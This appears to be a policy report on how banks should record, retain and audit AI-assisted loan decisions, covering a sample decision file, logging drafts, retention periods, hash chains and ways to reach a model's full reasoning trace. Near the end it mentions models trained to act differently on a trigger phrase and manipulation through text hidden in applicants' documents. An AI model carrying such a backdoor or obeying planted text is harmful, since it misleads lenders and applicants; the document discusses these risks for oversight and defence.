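|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Requested and returned: claude-opus-5-5. Effort high, limit 16,000 output tokens, summaries on. Reply complete | Records, testing |
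| Time of run | 2026-11-03T10:14:07-05:00 | Records |
| Instructions | Full text of prompt version 31 | Records, testing |
| Documents | Exact copies of the application, two payslips, three bank statements and a note of the bank's 2025 refusal | Records, later explanation |
| Retrieved sources | Lending policy version 12: debt limit of 40%, no transfers from relatives | Reasons, records |
| Tool calls | Credit report requested at 10:14:31; full report as received | Reasons, records |
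| Answer | "Refuse. Debt payments of $2,300 are 46% of the $5,000 salary. The $900 from a relative does not count." | Records, later explanation |
| How the bank established the reasons | 100 runs of each version on 5 November. Refusals fell from 82 to 12 with debts of $1,900, to 17 with the $900 shown as rent, and to 31 without the 2025 note. Changed surname: 79, inconclusive | Reasons, testing |
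| Reviewer | M. Ortiz, who may approve or refuse loans up to $50,000. Opened the recommendation first, then the payslips and statements. File open for 11 minutes on 4 November | Records, later explanation |
| Reviewer's own reasons | "Debts are too high on salary alone. I phoned the applicant, who confirmed that the $900 is a gift from an aunt and may stop." | Reasons, later explanation |
| Notice | Sent 6 November. Debt payments too high for income; transfers from a relative not accepted as income; previous refusal by this bank. Credit score disclosure attached | Reasons, records |
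| Reasoning products | Summary, written by the provider's software and unverified; the officer did not see it. Encrypted block, unreadable | Records |
| Proof of integrity | Hash of the whole file, timestamped by an outside service on 6 November | Records |

The third reason in the notice, the old refusal, appears in neither the model's answer nor the officer's note. The bank knows about it only from the reruns, and lists it because the officer had read a recommendation that the old refusal had probably changed. If the officer had decided before opening the recommendation, the bank could have argued that the old refusal played no part. The order in which the officer opened the documents is therefore worth recording.

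The file needs the model name from the reply as well as the one in the request. Anthropic notes that a router, or a fallback after a refusal, can move a request to another model without any change in the customer's code. In a multi-step conversation, the reply also lists any earlier reasoning that the API dropped. An investigator would want to know if the model read the credit report without access to its earlier reasoning about the payslips. At OpenAI, a model that reaches its token limit returns the status "incomplete", sometimes before it has written any visible answer. Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, so the hardest loan applications are probably the most likely to end this way.

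Regulation B lets lenders keep fewer documents when a computer makes the decision mechanically. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender that enters items from a written application into such a system, and decides from those items alone, may keep just the items. This suits the scorecard design but does not help much when a language model reads the documents, because the documents are then what the bank entered. Even with a scorecard, a bank that threw away the payslips could no longer show whether the model had misread them.

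The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends recording four things as evidence of human oversight: the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and how a case is escalated. It warns that an organisational chart is no substitute. In the example, the phone call is stronger evidence of a real review than the 11 minutes.

### Logging standards in preparation

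Two draft standards come closest to an official list of fields. The first is an international draft that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). Under this draft, a log entry can have a timestamp, the component or user it came from, an event code, the data and a severity rating. The time in the example follows the draft's recommended format, which includes the time zone. An event could be, for example, a user overriding the system. The draft's list of possible log contents includes inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and notes added by hand, but not a model's intermediate reasoning.

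The draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so it requires them to document and justify how they choose which events to log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the information that logs must capture. Much of it concerns faults: error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. An engineer could diagnose a crash from such a log, but it would contain little to explain why an applicant was refused.

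The second draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026 and ties logging to Article 12 of the AI Act. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A bank could probably do that with records of versions, inputs, outputs and errors. If the final standard keeps this definition, it will strengthen the view that Article 12 does not require a reasoning trace. A decision file needs more than the definition covers, because a bank may be unable to explain a particular refusal even when the system worked exactly as approved.

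Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical detail and the European one fits it into the AI Act. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished. CEN's planned publication dates are 30 May and 14 June 2027, about six months before the Act's rules for high-risk credit systems apply. In the United States, the OCC mentions retaining prompts, outputs and logs in its November framework but leaves the details to each bank.

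### Whether to keep the summary

A bank should keep any reasoning summary that the officer read before refusing the loan. The choice is more open when nobody read it.

The argument for keeping the summary is that it may contain a clue the bank would otherwise miss. If the summary in the example mentions the 2025 refusal, the bank will know which item to remove in its first test. A complete file is also easier to defend than one with the awkward parts deleted.

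The argument against keeping the summary in the file is that it may contradict the notice. It might describe the applicant's job as insecure, although the notice does not mention employment and the tests found no effect from it. The remark could come from a minor passage in the trace, or the summarising software could have invented it. The bank cannot find out which, but it would have to explain the sentence to the applicant's lawyer. A label such as "written by the provider's software, not checked against the model's reasoning" makes the sentence less damaging, but the sentence stays in the file.

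A contradiction may also mean that the stated reasons are wrong. If a summary mentions a factor missing from the notice, the bank should test that factor before it sends the notice. A bank that stores summaries without reading them takes on the legal risk but won't catch these errors.

The rule is broader when a bank closes or restricts an existing account. The CFPB then requires the bank to keep "any written or recorded information concerning the adverse action", even if nobody used it. A summary about a customer's reduced credit limit would almost certainly qualify.

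For routine refusals, it is probably better to switch summaries off and rely on reruns, and to use summaries when testing the system in bulk. If a bank's officers catch misread payslips by reading the summaries, the bank has good reason to leave them on, and should then store every one. Keeping only the summaries that agree with the notice would be the worst policy. Banks that want short status notes without summaries can use a trial setting at Anthropic that returns only the notes some models write between tool calls.

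### Whether to keep the encrypted block

The encrypted reasoning block is easy to mistake for a record of the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs saved by Anthropic's coding tool and finding a 600-character signature but no text. A bank using the default settings could archive such blocks for years before anyone noticed that they contained no readable reasoning.

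Keeping the encrypted block avoids a dispute over the retention rules and leaves a chance, however small, that the provider will one day agree or be ordered to decrypt it.

Reasoning blocks may contain personal data that the bank can neither read nor correct. Anthropic tells customers who remove personal data from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block that follows the data's first appearance. In a loan file, the applicant's details are in the first message, so a bank that removes the applicant's name must also remove every reasoning block.

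The provider's conditions for reusing a block also limit its value. A bank that moves to another cloud platform or closes an account may be left with blocks that no model it uses can read. Keeping the block is still reasonable if the bank marks it as unreadable in the file and deletes it on the same day as the documents it came from.

### Showing that nobody changed the file

Two years later, the applicant's lawyer may suspect that the bank wrote the officer's reasons after the complaint arrived. A *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file, helps to answer that suspicion. In the widely used SHA-256 method, the code is 64 characters long. Changing one digit of the salary in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

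A hash stored beside the file proves little, because anyone who can alter the file can also replace the hash. Banks can make this harder by linking the records:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where rₙ is record number n, H is the hash function, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash from the previous record. A change to record 500 then alters every later hash. An employee with control of the whole system could still recalculate all of them, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. *Write-once storage* adds a second protection by preventing anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date.

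Together, these measures can show that the officer's note existed on 6 November in exactly its present form. But a hash is valid whether the reasons in the note are true or false, so the measures do not show that the note is honest, that the officer read the payslips or that the old refusal mattered.

A hash does not show that the file is complete. A bank could run the model five times, choose the recommendation it liked and hash only that run. The international draft describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data is "accurate, complete and has not been tampered with", and a hash addresses only tampering. To help show that the file is complete, the bank can automatically number every request before the model answers and compare the total with the provider's bill. Somebody has to check the entries against the documents to confirm that they are accurate.

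### How long to keep it

| Record | Minimum period | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer loan: application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months | Notice to the applicant |
| US consumer account the bank closes or restricts | 25 months | Notice to the customer |
| US business loan | 12 months | Notice to the business |
| US loan to a business with revenue above $1 million | 60 days, or 12 months if the business asks in writing within that time for reasons or for the records to be kept | Notice to the business |
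| US fair-lending self-test | 25 months | When the bank has the results and has decided what to correct |
| Logs of an EU high-risk system, from December 2027 | Six months, or longer if its purpose or financial law requires | Not stated |
| US hospital medical record | Five years, often longer under state law | Not stated |
| Security documents under HIPAA | Six years | Creation, or when a policy was last in effect |
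| EU technical file for medical software | Ten years | Sale of the last device |

How long insurers must keep records varies by state, country and type of policy. The surname test in the example may count as a fair-lending self-test. If so, the bank must also keep records of the test's scope and method, and of any corrective action.

Since the deadline for ECOA lawsuits is generally five years, a bank would do well to keep the core of the file longer than that. The core consists of the facts the model used, its answer, the test results, the officer's reasons and the notice.

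EU data protection law, however, lets a firm hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*, and a related rule limits how long the firm may hold them. The blog datenschutz-notizen describes the AI Act's six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but that does not justify a bank keeping everything for ten years. The bank can keep the core of the file until the time for legal claims has passed and delete full bank statements earlier if other laws allow.

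Write-once storage makes early deletion difficult. One solution is to encrypt each applicant's documents with a separate key and destroy the key when the period ends. The bank can keep the hashes and still verify the rest of the chain. It should hash whole documents rather than single fields, since anyone could recover a surname from its hash by trying a list of common names.

### Zero retention and orders to preserve

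Many regulated firms want a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the model provider does not store their requests and replies. The firm's own file is then the only copy, so a logging mistake is permanent.

Such agreements have exceptions, including flagged content and legal holds, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention for its Fable and Mythos models unless it expressly authorises otherwise. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company changed this policy less than three months after introducing it, when business customers objected. A bank should therefore check what its contract requires for each model. Choosing zero retention can also stop a loan system from working, because Amazon's Bedrock service blocks requests from accounts with that setting if the model requires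 storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The setting applies to one region at a time, so a bank that chooses it only in Frankfurt could still have data stored in other regions.

A copy that the provider keeps for only 30 days would rarely help an applicant. A US applicant has 60 days just to ask for the reasons, and the provider may have deleted the copy by then.

An investigation or lawsuit overrides the normal deletion dates. Under Regulation B, a bank that knows it is under investigation, or that has received notice of a lawsuit under the ECOA, must keep the records until the matter ends. US courts generally expect a firm to start preserving evidence earlier, once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The GDPR lets firms refuse to erase data they need for legal claims. The bank therefore needs a way to suspend automatic deletion of a single applicant's records, including the prompt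 version and policy that the file refers to, which may be stored elsewhere. If the provider still has a copy of the records, the bank should ask the provider at once to preserve it.

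## Ways to reach the full trace

A bank, insurer or hospital that wants more than a summary can ask its model provider for full traces, rely on a supervisor or independent auditor to read them, or run a model whose full traces are visible.

| Route | Who reads the traces | Does it guard against distillation? | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the model provider | The firm's staff | Only through promises in the contract | Anthropic and OpenAI do not advertise it; unclear at Google |
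| The AI Act's rules for suppliers | The firm's developers and testers | Partly, if access is limited to tests | No; they start in December 2027 and may not cover traces |
| Order from the EU's AI Office | Officials and their experts | Yes | For some systems, but not a bank's own |
| Independent auditor or escrow | The auditor | Yes, if no copies leave the provider | Only as proposals |
| Open-weight model run in-house | The firm's staff | The developer has already published the model | Yes |

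### Asking the provider

Anthropic used to offer full traces through its sales staff. At the Claude 4 launch in May 2025, it called this option Developer Mode and intended it for "advanced prompt engineering", not for audits. That October, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still told customers who needed the full output "in rare cases" to contact sales. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026) referred AWS customers who needed it to their account team. McCanna wrote in June that full output required an enterprise agreement.

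By September, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the guide McCanna had cited, no longer mentioned an enterprise route, and Anthropic's November documentation doesn't mention one either. Amazon's Bedrock service accepts only "summarized" or "omitted" as display settings for Claude, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that some models return no reasoning text even when the customer asks for a summary. Anthropic may still make private exceptions, since Developer Mode was a sales arrangement, not a display setting. But a bank should not design its records around access it does not have in a signed contract.

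OpenAI says that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens, and its documentation mentions no exception for large customers. It is less clear whether Google makes exceptions for individual customers. VentureBeat reported that when Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in 2025, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind called the change "purely cosmetic", and the team acknowledged that developers valued the raw text.

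Buyers could mistake other enterprise features for access to reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise* advertises an interface through which security teams can retrieve session records "for audits and eDiscovery". McCanna found that the reasoning was missing from the session logs that Claude Code saves locally. A bank should ask for a sample record before assuming that the retrieved records contain more than the local logs.

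If a provider did agree to supply traces, the contract should name the models it covers, because Anthropic's and Amazon's later offers mentioned only Claude 4. Of the routes that involve the provider's own models, supplying traces is the riskiest for the provider, because they could leak from the bank's systems.

### Audit rights in financial contracts

Banks and insurers in the EU can also cite the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and prescribes terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. When a service supports a critical or important function, which lending may well be, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

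DORA is meant to keep financial firms running through outages, cyberattacks and supplier failures. An auditor could use rights under DORA to check how a model provider protects loan files or tests a new model version. The model's reasons for recommending that one applicant be refused are further from the law's purpose, so a provider would probably resist a request for traces. The bank's best reply is that it cannot monitor the quality of a service whose errors it cannot investigate. That argument is stronger for reading a sample of traces than for receiving all of them.

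The contract must also bind the company that can decrypt the reasoning blocks. A bank that rents Claude through Amazon has its agreement with Amazon, which may not be that company.

EU authorities can supervise a technology supplier directly if they designate it as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

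In June 2023, the US federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on third-party risk. They advised banks to negotiate audit rights and timely access to information. They said a bank with too little bargaining power to get these should understand what it is giving up and consider whether the risk is acceptable. The guidance does not bind model providers. The Bank Service Company Act lets the agencies examine some services that outside companies perform for banks, but it is uncertain whether examiners could use it to read traces.

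Hospitals have fewer ways to reach the full trace. Their HIPAA contracts must let the federal health department inspect a supplier's records on its use of patient data, but this requirement doesn't give hospitals the right to inspect those records themselves.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

From 2 December 2027 the AI Act will give some banks a stronger claim to information. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, according to the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute. If a bank builds a loan system on Claude, the bank is the provider and Anthropic is the supplier.

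Under the July 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small and mid-sized companies. The duty binds both parties, so a bank that never seeks an agreement could also be fined.

The agreement has to cover only what the bank needs for compliance. If Article 12 does not require logs to include reasoning, which is the more likely reading, the bank cannot demand traces for its logs. It has a better case for demanding them for testing, because it must show that the system is accurate. A few hundred traces from test files could show why the model keeps misreading a certain kind of payslip. The supplier could answer that comparing the model's figures with the payslips also reveals the errors. It could also cite the Act's preamble, under which suppliers do not have to compromise their trade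 secrets. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and these might settle how much suppliers must provide.

Article 25(2) of the AI Act covers finished AI systems. If a bank uses a general office assistant to assess borrowers and so becomes the provider under the Act, the company that sold the assistant must help it comply. The seller must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". That last duty comes closest in the article to letting a bank read a sample of traces.

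The seller owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The bank could argue that the sentence is not clear if the seller's advertising shows the assistant reviewing loan applications, but that argument would be weak from a bank that had ignored the terms.

The exception applies only to Article 25(2), so a company that supplies only a model cannot use it to avoid the written agreement under Article 25(4). The company can still refuse to sell for high-risk uses. A bank that needs help with a high-risk system should therefore agree on the permitted uses with its supplier before it starts building.

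Model providers also owe documents to companies that build on their general-purpose models, whether or not the finished system is high-risk. Article 53 has required this since August 2025, with a transition period until August 2027 for models already on the market. The minimum contents, in Annex XII, include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses the provider accepts;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
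- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected them.

These documents would help a bank describe the model in its own technical file. They would not show how the model handled a particular application, and Article 53 leaves trade secrets protected.

### Orders from the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, gained new powers in 2026. Article 75a lets it order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain those systems, and retain all data and documents it considers necessary to check compliance. Its officials may enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and bring in outside auditors. If a company defies a formal decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

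These powers are broad enough to cover reasoning traces a company has stored. A retention order could stop the company from deleting more of them, but it cannot recover those already deleted.

The main limitation is that the powers cover only some systems. They apply where the same company or group of companies developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. They also apply to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

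| System | Do the powers apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own assistant, used by a bank's staff | Yes, against OpenAI | One company developed the model and the system |
| Bank's loan system built on Claude | No | Different companies developed the model and the system |
| Bank's high-risk loan system built on its own model | No | Financial supervisors oversee such systems at financial institutions |
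| Diagnostic device built by a model provider | No | The Act excludes products under EU device law |

The national financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act for the high-risk systems of banks and insurers. It can demand documents from the bank, but the bank does not have the traces. The supervisor might try to obtain them from the model provider, but it is unclear whether it could force an American company to decrypt them.

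The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from their providers and, under certain conditions, evaluate a model through its API or source code. Such an evaluation would examine the model's compliance or large-scale risks, not why a bank refused a particular applicant.

This route protects well against distillation, because officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. For the same reason, the bank and the applicant would probably never see the trace. At most, they might benefit from a published decision that the provider had broken the rules.

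### Splitting traces among auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which many auditors check a trace but none sees all of it. A language model divides the trace into small segments and records how they depend on one another. Computer programs check the arithmetic, language models check simpler judgements, and people check the hard ones. The auditors submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them only when everyone has voted, so nobody can copy another's vote. A public blockchain records the votes, while the text of the trace stays in separate storage.

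The results are modest. On 200 examples with known errors and correct steps, TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among language models and 67.7% for the best single model. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes to simulate corrupt auditors, TRUST still scored higher than the majority vote (63.4% against 61.4%), but its score varied by nearly four points between runs. In another test, TRUST scored only 34.1% while a single model scored 60.9%, although that model was strongly biased towards traces it had written itself.

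Results looked better in a trial where fifteen doctoral students audited ten school-level mathematics problems. TRUST scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for people working without it, but with only ten problems the difference could easily be luck. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers cut the traces at random or at fixed lengths, so the method depends heavily on how well the first model divides the text.

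The paper's worked example also shows how hard it is to pay auditors properly. An auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and loses 8 for up to half of the wrong ones. A conscientious person who is wrong 30% of the time can expect

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

units per segment. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of segments contain no error. By the same formula, an auditor who approves everything without reading it would earn between 3.0 and 4.5 units, which is at least as much. The researchers recognise the problem and suggest planting segments with known errors to catch such auditors.

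Speed is a smaller concern. Dividing a trace takes five steps of 30 to 90 seconds each, or roughly 3 to 8 minutes. That is too slow for every loan but acceptable for a sample.

Dividing the trace into segments creates two difficulties for a bank. The segments of a loan trace would reveal details of the applicant's income and debts to anonymous strangers. And an auditor who sees only one segment can confirm that $2,300 is 46% of $5,000, but cannot tell that the summary left out a remark, three segments earlier, about the applicant's surname. Segments protect the provider against distillation better than open release does, but the provider still has to trust whoever runs the model that divides the trace, because that model reads all of it.

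### A reading room or a deposited key

Letting a single auditor read the traces in a controlled room avoids some of these problems. US courts use a similar arrangement in patent lawsuits, where one side's experts may inspect the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a few pages. A bank's auditor could read traces at the model provider's office under the same conditions.

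Suppose the auditor selects 300 of the bank's loan files, each with a trace of about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words. Reading the traces at 250 words a minute would take about 60 hours. The auditor could then report how often the summaries left out a correction or a doubt, without taking a copy of any trace text.

If the bank had stored the encrypted reasoning blocks, the auditor could choose the files and bring their blocks to the provider, which would decrypt them on the spot. The provider would not need to keep the traces itself, and could not easily replace an awkward trace with a better one. The auditor would still have to trust that the provider's software showed what the blocks actually contained.

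*Escrow* would help if the provider went out of business or refused to cooperate. In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. For reasoning traces, the provider could deposit decryption keys. The neutral company would decrypt a particular block when a court or supervisor ordered it to, or when an event named in the contract occurred. A stolen key would expose every trace encrypted with it, so the provider would need a different key for each customer and period.

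Both arrangements address the concern about distillation reasonably well, but neither has been put into practice for reasoning traces. A large bank, or several banks together, could ask for a reading room in their next contract. The provider would have to set aside some staff time but would not need to change the model.

### Running an open-weight model

A firm can get every trace if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI hides the reasoning of the models it hosts but publishes GPT-OSS with its reasoning readable. OpenAI's guide for companies that run the model, read here in Chinese translation (*gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*), says the software should normally return the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it. OpenAI advises against showing the raw reasoning to end users. It also tells developers to remove earlier reasoning from the conversation after the model gives a final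 answer, so a bank has to save the trace before its software discards it.

Storing the traces is easy, because 20,000 loan files a month at 4,000 tokens per trace would add roughly 300 megabytes of text a month to the bank's records. The traces of GPT-OSS-120B may be worth storing, because in Young's tests planted hints showed up far more often in the model's traces than in its answers.

The bank's control over the model may be more useful than the traces. Nobody can retire the model or change it without the bank's knowledge. The bank can set the temperature, read the probability of each token, and rerun an old file years later on the same version. The result may still differ slightly, since small rounding differences between runs can change which token comes next. Tests that remove one item from a file need only computing time.

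To have this control, the bank must accept weaker models and more work. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a model that misreads more payslips produces more wrong refusals, however well the bank can investigate them. Large models also need expensive hardware. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each require at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, though the larger version of GPT-OSS fits on one such chip.

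The bank must also do security work that a model provider would otherwise do. This includes protecting the servers, checking the downloaded files, fixing faults in the software that runs the model, and detecting attempts to manipulate the model through text hidden in an applicant's documents.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If a bank runs one on its own servers, no customer data has to go to China. But the developer could have trained the model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears, and neither ordinary tests nor the traces would reliably reveal this. Three federal agencies have also accused several of the companies behind these models of distilling American ones, so a later rule could force a US bank to replace its model at short notice. GPT-OSS and models from the French company Mistral avoid this problem, probably with some further loss of capability.

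Article 25(4) of the AI Act exempts free and open-source tools from the requirement for a written agreement, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. Read literally, this means a bank that downloads a DeepSeek model for a high-risk loan system needs an agreement with DeepSeek about information and technical access, which a standard licence barely covers. Article 53, however, exempts most open-source models from the documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The bank could therefore have every trace but fewer documents about the model.

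A bank that keeps readable traces also takes on duties. It can no longer refer requests for them to the provider, and EU applicants could probably obtain the parts that concern them. If a trace contains a remark about an applicant's surname, a court may ask why nobody at the bank read it. Before switching models, the bank should decide who will review the traces, how many they will review, and what happens when they find a problem. It could switch first for refusals, where the law requires reasons, and keep a closed model for reading documents when staff check every figure.
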